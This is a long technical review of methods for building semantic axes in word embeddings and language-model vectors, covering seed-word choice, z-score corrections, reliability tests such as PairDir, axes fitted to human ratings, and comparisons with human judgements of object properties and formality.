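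A coordinate with a very large spread is more damaging. Suppose the first coordinate holds the meaning, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the vocabulary, and the second is irrelevant, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. "Good" is at (1, 102) and "bad" at (−1, 98). The difference is (2, 4), so the axis lies mostly along the irrelevant coordinate, even though the two words differ there by only 0.4 standard deviations. "Pleasant" at (0.8, 95) then projects to 85.3 and "nasty" at (−0.8, 105) to 93.6, so the axis wrongly places "nasty" nearer the "good" end.

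The usual correction is to turn each coordinate into a z-score, by subtracting its mean μⱼ across many words and dividing by its standard deviation σⱼ:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

"Good" becomes (1, 0.2) and "bad" becomes (−1, −0.2), so their difference is (2, 0.4). "Pleasant" now projects to 0.69 and "nasty" to −0.69. Like the linear classifier, this correction discounts directions in which words vary a lot. Other corrections remove the strongest principal components of the whole vocabulary, or rescale the space so that it has the same spread in every direction. Each of these can also remove meaning, because a direction with a large spread may matter.

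The correction also changes the cosine between "good" and "bad" from almost 1 to exactly −1. This happens because the average word, which becomes the new origin, is the midpoint between them in this example, so it isn't evidence that the poles are antipodal.

Lucy and colleagues calculated the means and standard deviations for their z-scores from about 370,000 words in Wikipedia. Z-scores improved their BERT axes but made the GloVe axes slightly worse, so the correction doesn't help every kind of embedding.

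### Testing the seed words

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected the seed words of earlier studies of bias and found little guidance on how to choose them. They proposed measuring the coherence of two seed sets by building an axis from them, projecting the whole vocabulary onto it and checking how far apart the two sets lie. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), a replication, took the difference between the set averages as the axis, using embeddings trained on 8,888 New York Times articles. It reproduced the finding that sets with similar meanings have lower coherence.

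A low score is a useful warning, but a high score is weaker evidence because the axis is tested on the same words that define it. For example, if two sets of five random vectors in 300 dimensions have independent coordinates with a variance of 1, the sets lie about 11 standard deviations apart on the axis between their averages, even though that axis has no meaning. Real embeddings have fewer effective dimensions, which reduces this spurious separation but does not eliminate it.

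Testing an axis on words left out of it avoids this circularity. Lucy and colleagues removed one adjective from each pole, built the axis from the rest and computed the cosine between each removed adjective and the axis. They repeated this for all the adjectives and averaged the cosines for each pole, reversing the sign for the negative one. They called an axis consistent if neither average was below zero. Three student annotators separately ranked the five methods from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) by how well their axes described groups of occupations, and the ranks were averaged.

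| Vectors | Average consistency | Consistent axes, out of 723 | Average human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 | 3.49 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 | 3.58 |
| BERT, random sentences, z-scores | 0.111 | 468 | 2.64 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 436 | 3.33 |
| BERT, selected sentences, z-scores | 0.133 | 512 | 1.97 |

Selecting sentences and computing z-scores each improved the results, and using both improved them most. Without either step, BERT did worse than GloVe, a much simpler model. The more consistent methods also got better ranks from the annotators, although five methods are too few to establish a rule. The annotators judged whether an adjective was related to an occupation, which is a weaker test than whether it describes the people who do the job. The best BERT method placed health occupations near "unhealthy", presumably because doctors and nurses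 appear in texts about illness.

Even the best method left about 30 per cent of the axes inconsistent. The worst GloVe axes included east–west and left-handed–right-handed, and the BERT methods also did poorly on lower-class–upper-class. The threshold of zero is lenient, because both averages would come out positive about three times in ten even if the seeds were independent random vectors.

#### Are the pairs parallel?

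Boutyline and Johnston, in the 2023 preprint *Forging Better Axes*, tested several measures of reliability. PairDir, which measures how nearly parallel the difference vectors of the seed pairs are, predicted the accuracy of an axis best. *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a tutorial for the text-analysis package text2map, applies PairDir to eight seed pairs for a soft–hard axis in word2vec embeddings.

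| Pair | PairDir |
|---|---|
| soft–hard | 0.297 |
| softest–hardest | 0.256 |
| softer–harder | 0.229 |
| supple–tough | 0.192 |
| fluffy–firm | 0.144 |
| pliable–rigid | 0.124 |
| mushy–solid | 0.110 |
| delicate–dense | −0.004 |
| Average | 0.169 |

The pair "delicate" and "dense" contributes nothing to the shared direction. Boutyline and Johnston replaced "delicate" with each of about 100,000 other words, took the 100 that gave the highest scores, and chose a replacement from these by hand. The tutorial shows why a person needs to make the final choice. When it pairs 100 random words with "dense", "vomitous" scores highest, at 0.057, which is far below most of the real pairs but above "delicate".

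These cosines look low for pairs that supposedly share a direction, but an average can be much better than its parts. Treat 0.169 as the average cosine c between the differences of two pairs, and suppose that whatever the pairs don't share is independent. The cosine between the average of n scaled differences and the shared direction is then

√(nc / (1 + (n − 1)c))

The estimate is 0.41 for a single pair and 0.79 for eight pairs, and it reaches 0.9 at about 21 pairs. It is too high for this list, because soft–hard, softer–harder and softest–hardest are almost the same pair. These three also have the highest scores, so near-duplicates can make a list look reliable without adding much information.

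PairDir can't detect a confound either. In the earlier toy example, the differences (2, 0, 1), (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, −1) have an average cosine of 0.63, even though their average points exactly along the intended meaning. Repeating (2, 0, 1) three times gives an average cosine of 1, but the axis is contaminated by word frequency, so a researcher who picked seeds by PairDir alone would choose the worse set.

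*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) points out that even mismatched pairs such as France–London tend to have similar directions, because countries as a group differ from cities as a group. A fair test of the pairs therefore compares them with the same words wrongly paired. The differences of correct pairs are more parallel than those of mismatched pairs, though still closer to a right angle than to parallel. This comparison doesn't test the axis, because re-pairing the words leaves the average difference unchanged. To test the axis, a researcher can build many axes from random words of similar frequency and see how often one predicts human ratings as well as the real axis does.

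In *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2025) test a list of seed words using artificial documents. They start with documents made of seed words and gradually replace these with random words. If the list is reliable, the documents' similarity to the axis falls steadily as the share of random words grows. They use the slope of this decline to measure the list's reliability.

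All of these tests measure how well the seeds agree with each other, not whether different methods agree. For measures of gender bias in word embeddings, scores are mostly consistent across repeated training runs, but different scoring formulas generally disagree. The tests also do not establish that the seeds capture the property the researcher has in mind, which requires some outside evidence.

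### Fitting an axis to human ratings

Erk and Apidianaki used human ratings as that evidence and put them into the construction of the axis itself. Suppose people rate the danger of a dolphin at 2.1 and of a tiger at 4.9 on a five-point scale. The projections of the two words should then differ in proportion. For each rated word i with vector wᵢ and rating yᵢ, they looked for an axis f that satisfies wᵢ · f = c yᵢ + b as closely as possible, where c and b convert ratings into positions on the axis. The loss, which the fitting procedure makes as small as it can, is the sum of the squared errors:

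J_f = Σ (wᵢ · f − c yᵢ − b)²

They added the seed words in two ways. One was to include them among the rated words, with invented ratings slightly beyond the highest and lowest real ones. The other was a second loss, which grows as f turns away from the seed axis d:

J_d = 1 − cos(d, f)

With several seed axes, J_d is the sum over all of them, but a single averaged axis worked better. The combined loss is

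J = α J_f + (1 − α) J_d

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the ratings. Small values worked best, 0.02 to 0.05 for GloVe. This doesn't mean that the ratings hardly mattered, because J_f adds up errors over many words and can be far larger than J_d.

The main data were ratings of objects in nine categories, such as animals, clothing and cities, for properties such as size, danger and cost. Most categories had 50 items. Erk and Apidianaki used six combinations of category and property for tuning and tested the methods on the other 50 combinations, with a separate axis for each. They divided the words into five parts, fitted the axis on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

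The measure was the share of word pairs that the axis puts in the same order as the ratings, so chance is 0.5. The test set, a fifth of 50 words, gives few pairs, so an extended measure also counted pairs of one test word and one training word. On the extended measure, ranking the words by frequency scored 0.58 and random scores got 0.49.

| Vectors | Seeds only | Ratings only | Ratings and seed words | Ratings and seed axis | Ratings with both |
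|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The seed axes beat word frequency by a modest margin with GloVe and BERT, but did not beat it with RoBERTa. Ratings alone did even worse than the seed axes. The combination of ratings, seed words and seed axis was best in every row of the table, and with GloVe it improved on the seed axis in all 50 cases.

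The improvement was largest where the seed axes were weakest, averaging 27.3 percentage points in the weakest fifth of cases and 1.7 in the strongest fifth. Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 for the cost of living in US states but stayed at 0.87 for the gender of first names. Seeds capture gender unusually well, and Joseph and Morgan (2020) likewise found that word embeddings reflect survey data on beliefs about people much better for gender than for race.

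The ant's place in a ranking of 13 animals by size shows how fitting the axis to people's ratings helped. People ranked the ant second smallest, but the seed axis ranked it third largest, just below the whale and the mammoth. The fitted axis ranked it sixth smallest, which is closer but still too high.

#### Why ratings alone failed

GloVe vectors have 300 entries, and a training set here has about 40 words. With more unknowns than equations, some axis can reproduce almost any set of ratings. Erk and Apidianaki confirmed this by shuffling the ratings among the words, which made the ratings meaningless. The method still fit them perfectly every time. The seed words narrow the choice to axes that also agree with the dictionary meaning of the property.

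The loss J_f has another weakness. If f, c and b are all 0, every term is 0 whatever the ratings are, so a perfect fit need not contain any information about the ratings. This may help explain a later result by Neu, Dillon and Erk in *Rating-based property axes*. They applied the method without seeds to 1,200 nouns that people had rated for several aspects of being alive, such as movement and the ability to think. The method ordered only 51.6 per cent of the test pairs correctly. This time there were about three times as many training words as dimensions, so a shortage of ratings can't be the whole explanation.

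Neu and colleagues replaced J_f with a loss that concerns only the order of the words. Take a pair in which people rated b above a, and let s_a and s_b be the scores that the axis gives the two words. The pair contributes

max(0, m − s_b + s_a)

which is 0 once b scores higher than a by at least a margin m. An axis of zeros no longer works, since every pair would then contribute m. Without any seeds, this method ordered 78.3 per cent of the test pairs of nouns correctly, and its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratings.

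#### How large the gain really is

The extended measure gives a fitted axis too high a score. A fitted axis could put the training words in exactly the right order but contain no information about new words and place them all in the middle. A new word would still fall, on average, on the correct side of about three quarters of the training words, because most of them lie further from the middle than the new word's true position or on the other side of the middle. With 40 training words and 10 test words, such an axis would score about 0.72 overall.

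Neu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the object ratings with different GloVe vectors and reported both measures.

| Method | Test pairs only | Extended measure |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Erk and Apidianaki's combined loss | 0.701 | 0.779 |
| Order-based loss, no seeds | 0.703 | 0.797 |

The ratings improve accuracy on pairs of unseen words by about 7 percentage points, roughly half the gain on the extended measure. They are still worth collecting, since each axis needs only about 40.

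Unlike a seed axis, a fitted axis also gives predictions on the same scale as the ratings. Erk and Apidianaki measured the mean squared error of these predictions, and the best GloVe axes had a median of 0.7. The ratings had a variance of 1, so guessing the average for every word would give an error of about 1. The corresponding medians for BERT and RoBERTa were 2.0 and 1.9, so these axes were useful for ordering words but worse than guessing the average at predicting individual ratings.

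Ratings added little where the seeds already worked. Erk and Apidianaki also tested their method on 1,160 words that people had rated for complexity and 1,274 rated for formality, using five seed pairs for each property, such as work–employment for complexity. With GloVe, the seed axes scored 0.74 for complexity and 0.73 for formality, while the method that had performed best on objects scored 0.72 and 0.69. Word frequency alone scored 0.65 and 0.63, close enough to suggest that these axes partly measure how common a word is.

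Fitting an axis requires human ratings, which don't exist for most languages and most properties. Erk and Apidianaki suggest translating the English ones. Their ratings were averages over people who saw each word without context, so they hide disagreements between raters and differences between a word's senses. In social research, fitting also builds the raters' own prejudices into the axis. Because the axis is fitted to the ratings of its training words, only its predictions for other words are evidence about the model.

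## Agreement with human ratings of objects

Erk and Apidianaki fitted their axes to ratings that Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) had collected to test axes built from seed words alone. The earlier paper, *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, addresses a limit of cosine similarity, which gives each pair of words only one score. People think of dolphins and alligators as similar in size but very different in danger. The paper's method, semantic projection, compares words along seed axes, so the two animals can be close together for size and far apart for danger.

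### Fifty-two comparisons with people

Grand and colleagues chose nine categories: animals, mythological creatures, professions, sports, clothing, weather phenomena and three sets of proper names (first names, US states and cities around the world). Each category had about 50 items, except animals (34) and weather phenomena (37). Pairing the categories with 17 features gave 153 possible combinations, some of them senseless, such as names by temperature. The researchers picked 45 pairs by intuition, then added pairs with the features that 50 online participants said they would be most likely to use to describe each category, for a total of 56.

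For each combination, 25 people in the United States rated every item on a slider from 0 to 100. The ends of the slider were labeled with the seed words, for instance "small, little or tiny" and "large, big or huge". Because people use sliders differently, the researchers converted each person's ratings to z-scores before averaging them. They dropped four combinations on which the participants hardly agreed with each other, including clothing by size, which left 52.

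The researchers used GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words of web text. They computed each axis by averaging the nine differences between the vectors of three words at one pole and three at the other, and they used the same size axis for animals, cities and states. They compared projections with human ratings using the ordinary correlation, which a few extreme items can inflate, and the share of item pairs that the projections put in the same order as the ratings. Erk and Apidianaki also used the second measure.

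The median correlation was 0.47 and the median share of pairs in the right order was 65 per cent. In 32 of the 52 combinations, both scores were significantly better than chance.

| Feature | Correlation with human ratings in each category |
|---|---|
| Gender | names 0.94, professions 0.92, sports 0.85, mythological creatures 0.82, clothing 0.81, animals 0.70 |
| Danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
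| Wetness | animals 0.79, weather 0.51 |
| Temperature | states 0.57, weather 0.47 |
| Wealth | names 0.53, professions 0.53, states 0.52, sports 0.43, clothing 0.37 |
| Age | names 0.62, clothing 0.56, professions 0.24 |
| Valence (good–bad) | mythological creatures 0.64, professions 0.38 |
| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
| Intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47, cities 0.18, states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
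| Location (indoors–outdoors) | sports 0.65, clothing 0.32, professions −0.13 |
| Arousal | professions 0.52, sports 0.28, cities 0.00 |
| Politics (liberal–conservative) | states 0.37 |
| Religiosity | cities 0.46, states −0.11 |
| Speed | animals 0.36, sports 0.03 |
| Weight | animals 0.07 |
| Loudness | animals −0.08 |
| Cost | states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |

Scores for gender and danger agreed with human ratings in every category, and scores for cost agreed in none. Several other features agreed only in some categories. Intelligence scores matched the ratings well for first names and badly for animals. This is odd if the score measures knowledge, since a name has no intelligence. Human ratings of names can only record stereotypes, and the web text evidently contains the same stereotypes.

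An embedding can contain information about a property even when the axis for that property correlates poorly with human ratings. The size axis ordered animals fairly well, and large animals are heavy, so the vectors must contain a good deal of information about weight, yet the weight axis failed. The problem is probably the axis, because "light" also refers to brightness and "heavy" also goes with rain, traffic and metal. Erk and Apidianaki's refitting supports this explanation, since using ratings produced a working axis for the cost of living in US states, where seed words had failed.

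Grand and colleagues checked how well the nine differences behind each axis agreed. The average cosine between one difference and the mean of the other eight was 0.53, compared with 0.10 when the mean came from another feature's differences. The 0.53 overstates the agreement because the nine differences are built from only six words. Six unrelated vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other, would give 0.43.

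Other embeddings did no better than GloVe. The median correlation was 0.42 for BERT, 0.41 for FastText, 0.33 for word2vec and 0.26 for ELMo. ELMo is an early model that, like BERT, computes a word's vector from the sentence it appears in.

#### Disagreement among the raters

No axis can be expected to match human ratings better than people match each other. To estimate this ceiling, Grand and colleagues split the participants into two halves and correlated the average ratings from each half; the median correlation was 0.94. Measured against this ceiling, the axes' median correlation with human ratings rises from 0.47 to 0.52.

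The 2018 preprint by Grand, Blank and colleagues, *Semantic Projection*, used a lower ceiling, based on how well one participant agreed with the average of the others. The median agreement was 0.76, so the same 0.47 became 0.61 after adjustment. For the order of pairs, the adjusted score was 90 per cent in the preprint and 74 per cent in the published version. An adjusted score therefore means little unless the reader knows which ceiling was used. The adjusted scores for pairs also overstate how well the axes did, because they don't account for guessing. The axes were about 15 points above chance, while one half of the raters predicted the other half at 38 points above chance. The preprint's ceiling also shows that an axis, at 0.47, agrees with the group less well than a typical member does, at 0.76.

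Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain most of the failures. Across the 52 combinations, the correlation between the raters' reliability and the success of the axis was only 0.39.

Extreme items such as whales and mice explain some of the agreement. When the researchers removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 successful combinations, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The raters' reliability also fell, from 0.95 to 0.90, and a regression found no significant difference between the two declines. Much of the agreement therefore comes from items in the middle of the scale.

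### What the second pole adds

In the preprint, Grand and colleagues also projected the objects onto each pole separately. Using both poles matched the ratings better than using either alone, which suggests that subtracting "small" from "large" is not redundant. The median correlation with the ratings was 0.47 with both poles, 0.18 with only the pole that stood for more of a feature (such as "large", "big" and "huge"), and 0 with only the pole that stood for less.

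The published version gives a single median of 0.06 for projection onto one pole, between the preprint's two values. It also adds a stricter test, which compares the two-pole axis with whichever single pole had turned out to fit the ratings better in each combination. The two-pole axis, made by subtracting one pole from the other, still fit better.

The result is partly evidence that the two poles of an axis, such as "large" and "small", generally do not lie in opposite directions from zero. If "small" were exactly the negative of "large", then "large" minus "small" would be twice "large", and both would put the animals in the same order. "Large" alone would then agree with human ratings as well as the difference does, but it agrees less well.

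The poles could still be antipodal around a neutral point elsewhere, but the scores can't show whether they are. Suppose the first coordinate reflects how often writers discuss a thing's size, and the second reflects the size itself. Let "large" be (3, 1), "small" (3, −1) and the neutral "medium" (3, 0), so the poles are antipodal around "medium". The whale is (1, 0.8), the horse (1.5, 0.3) and the mouse (2, −0.8). Suppose instead that largeness and smallness are separate features with their own coordinates. Then "large" is (3, 1, 0), "small" is (3, 0, 1) and "medium" is (3, 0, 0), so the displacements from "medium" to the two poles are at a right angle. The whale becomes (1, 0.8, 0), the horse (1.5, 0.3, 0) and the mouse (2, 0, 0.8). The table gives the dot products.

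| Animal | Antipodal poles: "large" alone | Antipodal poles: "large" − "small" | Separate features: "large" alone | Separate features: "large" − "small" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whale | 3.8 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| horse | 4.8 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| mouse | 5.2 | −1.6 | 6.0 | −0.8 |

In both arrangements, ranking the objects by "large" alone puts the mouse first, because the shared coordinate outweighs the others. Subtracting "small" cancels that coordinate and restores the right order. The improvement from adding the second pole is therefore evidence of a large shared component, but it doesn't distinguish one two-sided scale from two one-sided ones.

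### One size axis for animals and another for vehicles

"Large" is a relative word. Writers call some mice large and some elephants small, even though the elephants are much bigger, so how often an animal's name occurs near "large" or "small" depends partly on what size is normal for that animal. The attributes that go with size also differ between categories. Elephants differ from rabbits in their diet and habitat, while an aircraft carrier differs from a skateboard in its crew and fuel. Size therefore plainly violates an assumption in Korchinski and colleagues' explanation of parallel directions, which is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others.

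Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019), in *Context Matters*, tried two remedies. First, they changed the training text. They trained one word2vec model on about 70 million words of Wikipedia articles about animals and another on about 50 million words about transport and travel, and compared both with a model trained on all 2 billion words of English Wikipedia. Second, they replaced the adjectives at the ends of the axis with objects. For the size of animals, the axis ran from "bird", "rabbit" and "rat" to "lion", "giraffe" and "elephant". For vehicles, it ran from objects such as "skateboard" and "scooter" to ones such as "spaceship" and "carrier".

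The axes were tested on ten other animals and ten other vehicles, with 12 features for each group. Half the features were concrete, such as size, speed and furriness, and half were subjective, such as cuteness and usefulness. Between 18 and 33 people rated each feature from 1 to 5 after seeing the object's name and three photographs. The table averages the 12 correlations in each group.

| Training text | Ends of the axis | Animals | Vehicles |
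|---|---|---|---|
| Same domain as the objects | objects | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| The other domain | objects | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| All of Wikipedia | objects | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Same domain as the objects | adjectives | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| The other domain | adjectives | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| All of Wikipedia | adjectives | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Objects usually worked better than adjectives, giving the best result for 18 of the 24 features and tying for five. Adjectives did better only for the danger of animals. Training on one domain instead of all of Wikipedia helped less consistently. It gave the best result for 13 features and tied for nine, although it used less than a twentieth as much text. The advantage was much clearer for animals than for vehicles. With adjectives, training on transport articles gave slightly worse results for vehicles than training on all of Wikipedia.

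For the size of animals, the correlation with human ratings was 0.47 when adjectives defined the axis and the embeddings were trained on all of Wikipedia. It rose to 0.60 when objects defined the axis instead, and to 0.93 when the training text was also limited to the animal articles. It dropped to 0.65 when half of the training text came from the transport articles and the total amount stayed about the same.

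The individual correlations are imprecise because each is based on only ten objects. A correlation of 0.6 over ten objects has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. The consistent advantage across 24 features is more convincing, though features within a group use the same ten objects, so they aren't independent tests.

The object axes also have an advantage over the adjective axes, because a researcher who puts rats at one end and elephants at the other has already supplied six correct answers. The axis then includes every other difference between those animals, and some of these may predict the size of a bear or a duck without being about size. Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert (2025) give a similar example in *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings*. If a banana is the only sweet food among the examples that define an axis, the axis might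 measure how yellow a food is. The higher correlations therefore show that an axis predicts better when its ends come from the category being rated, but not that it is a purer measure of size.

A single adjective axis can be useful across categories, but its agreement with human ratings varies. Grand and colleagues' one size axis reached 0.67 for animals and 0.70 for mythological creatures, but fell to 0.35 for US states and 0.14 for cities. A researcher still needs a common axis to compare a bear with a bicycle, but can use an axis made for animals when ranking only animals.

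### Which properties can be recovered at all

When an axis fails, either the seed words were poor or the property isn't in the vectors. A trained classifier helps separate these explanations because it can search the whole space for a pattern. In *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) trained classifiers on word2vec vectors to decide whether a thing has a property, such as being dangerous or having wheels. The examples came from a collection of properties that people had listed for 638 concepts, and the researchers added checked examples of things that lack each property.

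They used logistic regression and a small neural network as classifiers. As a baseline, they labelled a word as having the property if it was among the nearest neighbours of the average of the positive examples. This baseline works when things with the property are similar in general, so a classifier that does much better must be using more specific information than general similarity.

The F1 score combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. F1 depends on how common the property is among the examples, so the last column of the table gives the F1 from labelling every word as positive.

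| Property | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | Neural network | Everything labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has wheels | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| found in seas | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| used in cooking | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| dangerous | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| kills | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| made of wood | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
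| red | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| yellow | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens predicted that vectors would capture properties that affect what a thing does or what people do with it, but not its colour or material. The results for red and yellow fit this prediction. Text is a poor guide to colour because writers seldom mention an object's colour when everyone knows it. For example, Kumar and colleagues cite the finding that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana".

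The scores for danger and killing are only about 10 points above the uninformed baseline in the last column. Individual cases are better evidence. The classifiers labelled the rhinoceros as dangerous and the giraffe and zebra as safe. They also labelled methamphetamine and hepatitis C as dangerous, although most of the dangerous things in the data were weapons or animals.

The results for black and wood contradict the prediction, but probably because of the examples used. Many of the black things were animals, and many of the things not made of wood were animals or food, so a classifier could score well by recognizing animals and food without any information about colour or material. For danger, killing and being found in seas, the researchers had a second set of examples in which positive and negative cases were more alike. The classifiers scored at most a few points lower on these sets,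 which the table uses for those three properties.

An axis can also correlate with ratings of a property because it separates groups of objects. Grand and colleagues tested each category separately, so differences between categories, such as animals and cities, couldn't raise the scores, but differences between subgroups within a category could. Suppose half of the animals live in water and have an average wetness of 1, half live on land and have an average of −1, and ratings within each half have a standard deviation of 0.5. An axis that separated the two halves but ordered the animals within each at random would have a correlation of about 0.89 with the ratings and put about 76 per cent of pairs in the right order. The real wetness axis had a correlation of 0.79 and also put 76 per cent of pairs in the right order. It may contain finer information about wetness, but these two scores aren't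 enough to establish that. A fairer test would report how well the axis orders objects within each subgroup.

Classifiers also provide narrower evidence than axes do, because they show only whether a boundary separates things with a property from things without it. They do not show whether distance from the boundary reflects degree, such as how dangerous something is. A property they recover may also be one-sided, like "has wheels", which has no opposite pole.

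### Language models from 2025 and 2026

Kumar and colleagues looked for properties of objects in the vectors of recent language models, using descriptions instead of seed words. To measure sweetness, they took the dot product of a food's vector with the vector for "a very sweet food". They tested this on 590 foods and six taste dimensions, including saltiness and bitterness. With Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, the average score was 53.5 per cent, hardly better than guessing which of two foods is sweeter or saltier. They found that descriptions and foods occupied different parts of the space. The result resembles the failure of single poles in GloVe, since this method also uses only one pole.

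The score rose to 72.4 per cent after the researchers trained the model further on 123 properties of other kinds, such as "long river". The training pulled each description towards seven examples, such as the Nile, and away from four properties that those examples lack. Three of those four were close alternatives, such as "short river", so the training reintroduced the opposite pole. The gain carried over to tastes, which suggests that the original model already held much of the information in a form that a simple dot product couldn't extract. But the training changed the vectors, so the higher score doesn't measure the original model's geometry.

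Other researchers ask the model for ratings instead of analysing its vectors. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared the answers of five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, with those of 20 people for 766 words. Larger models agreed more closely with people, but unevenly across the ten dimensions, and size accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in overall agreement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words. The models matched people on features that don't depend on the senses or movement but fell short on those that do, which is roughly the division Sommerauer and Fokkens had expected in word2vec. A model's answer depends on its whole computation, so even perfect agreement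 wouldn't show that any single direction orders the words.

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) report high correlations with human ratings of 360 words on adjective scales such as soft–hard. This is the closest recent evidence for axes in hidden states. None of these newer studies repeats the 52 comparisons of objects, so the median of 0.47 from GloVe remains the best general estimate for objects on unfitted axes. Agreement in those comparisons ranges from almost perfect on the gender of names to none on the cost of cities.

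## Formality and other differences of style

An axis from casual to formal is harder to find than an axis for size or goodness because it has to separate near-synonyms. "Verify" and "test", for example, can describe the same act and differ mainly in register, the kind of situation in which people use each word. An axis for size separates words for things that themselves differ in size, such as "whale" and "mouse".

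The vectors of two near-synonyms differ only slightly. By Levy and Goldberg's equation, the difference depends on the contexts that favour one word over the other, and near-synonyms share most of their contexts. Suppose the difference within a pair of seed words has an intended part along the axis and an unrelated part of length 1 at a right angle to it. The cosine between the whole difference and the axis is then 0.89 for opposites with an intended part of length 2, but 0.45 for near-synonyms with an intended part of length 0.5. If the unrelated parts are independent from pair to pair, a researcher has to average sixteen near-synonym pairs to reach 0.89.

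Formal words tend to be rarer and longer than casual ones, and to belong to certain topics. "Purchase"–"buy" and "assistance"–"help" are reasonable seed pairs for formality, but in both pairs the formal word is also longer and rarer, and averaging over pairs can't remove a difference that they all share.

Text contains evidence of register because people seldom change register in the middle of a remark. Akama, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Style-sensitive Word Vectors*, assumed that all the words in an utterance have the same style, so they gave a version of word2vec a wider context window to let it also learn from words further away. Their tests on a new dataset of stylistic similarity between words supported the assumption.

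### What people rate as formal

*Inducing Lexical Style Properties for Paraphrase and Genre Differentiation* (Pavlick and Nenkova, 2015) defined formal language as the way one talks to a superior and casual language as the way one talks to friends. It defined complex language as what academics and domain experts use, and simple language as what people use with children or non-native speakers. For each contrast, seven online workers rated each of 1,000 phrases on a slider from 0 to 100. On average, a worker's ratings correlated at about 0.65 with the mean of the others' ratings. The workers agreed closely about "scrutiny" and "all that stuff" but not about "radio" or "his speech".

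Pavlick and Nenkova also computed a formality score without using any vectors. They took about 7 million words of debate in the European Parliament as formal text and 2 million words of telephone conversation as casual text, and scored each phrase w by

formality(w) = log [P(w | parliament) / P(w | both together)]

For complexity, they did the same with ordinary and simplified Wikipedia articles. The formality score correlated at 0.66 with the average human rating, about as well as a typical worker's ratings did, and the complexity score correlated at 0.44. A ratio of two counts is therefore a strong baseline for any formality axis.

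However, the score mixes formality with subject matter. A phrase that occurs only in the parliamentary text gets the highest possible score, log(9/7) or 0.25, whether it is formal or merely names parliamentary business. For example, "united nations" scored very high and "birthday" very low.

Workers compared the phrases in 3,000 pairs of paraphrases, which keep the subject the same. The majority saw no difference of style in only 9 per cent of the pairs. In the rest, the scores put the two phrases in the right order 68 per cent of the time for formality and 74 per cent for complexity. If scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, the correlations on unrelated phrases correspond to about 73 per cent of pairs in the right order for formality and 65 per cent for complexity. By that estimate, the scores were less accurate for formality on paraphrases than on unrelated phrases, but more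 accurate for complexity.

Formality and complexity are also hard to tell apart. When workers rated 900 sentences from 18 genres, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.7. An axis that perfectly reproduced the complexity ratings would therefore look like a good formality axis to anyone who checked it only against formality. The most useful test sentences are those where the two properties differ, such as "has dr. miller left the courtroom?", which is formal but simple.

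Pavlick and Nenkova scored the sentences in two ways. Averaging the scores of all the words gave a correlation of 0.44 with the formality ratings, close to the agreement among the workers (0.47). The second method used only words that belong to a set of paraphrases, counting how often the writer chose a formal member of the set when a more casual one was available, and gave a correlation of 0.18. For whole genres, the correlation fell less, from 0.77 to 0.63. Some of this loss must come from discarding most of the words, which leaves little to count in a short sentence. But topic still seems to account for a good part of the formality score that a sentence gets from averaging its words.

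### Axes from seven pairs of seed words

In *Representation Of Lexical Stylistic Features In Language Models' Embedding Space*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023) built axes for complexity, formality and figurativeness (how non-literally an expression is meant), using only seven pairs of seed words for each. By the calculation above, seven pairs of near-synonyms would give an axis with a cosine of about 0.80 with the intended direction, so they could plausibly produce a usable axis even when each pair is a poor guide.

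Lyu and colleagues tested the axes on five datasets and found all three properties in the embeddings. Static embeddings were more accurate on words and short phrases, while contextual vectors from transformers were more accurate on whole sentences. They attribute part of the transformers' weakness on single words to anisotropy, the crowding of hidden states into a small part of the space. Converting the coordinates to z-scores corrected some of it.

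Transformers probably have the advantage on sentences because they use context. In "that movie was straight fire", a transformer can adjust its representation of "fire" to the surrounding words, whereas an average of static embeddings doesn't mark the word as slang. A single word has no context, and is also an unusual input for a model trained on running text.

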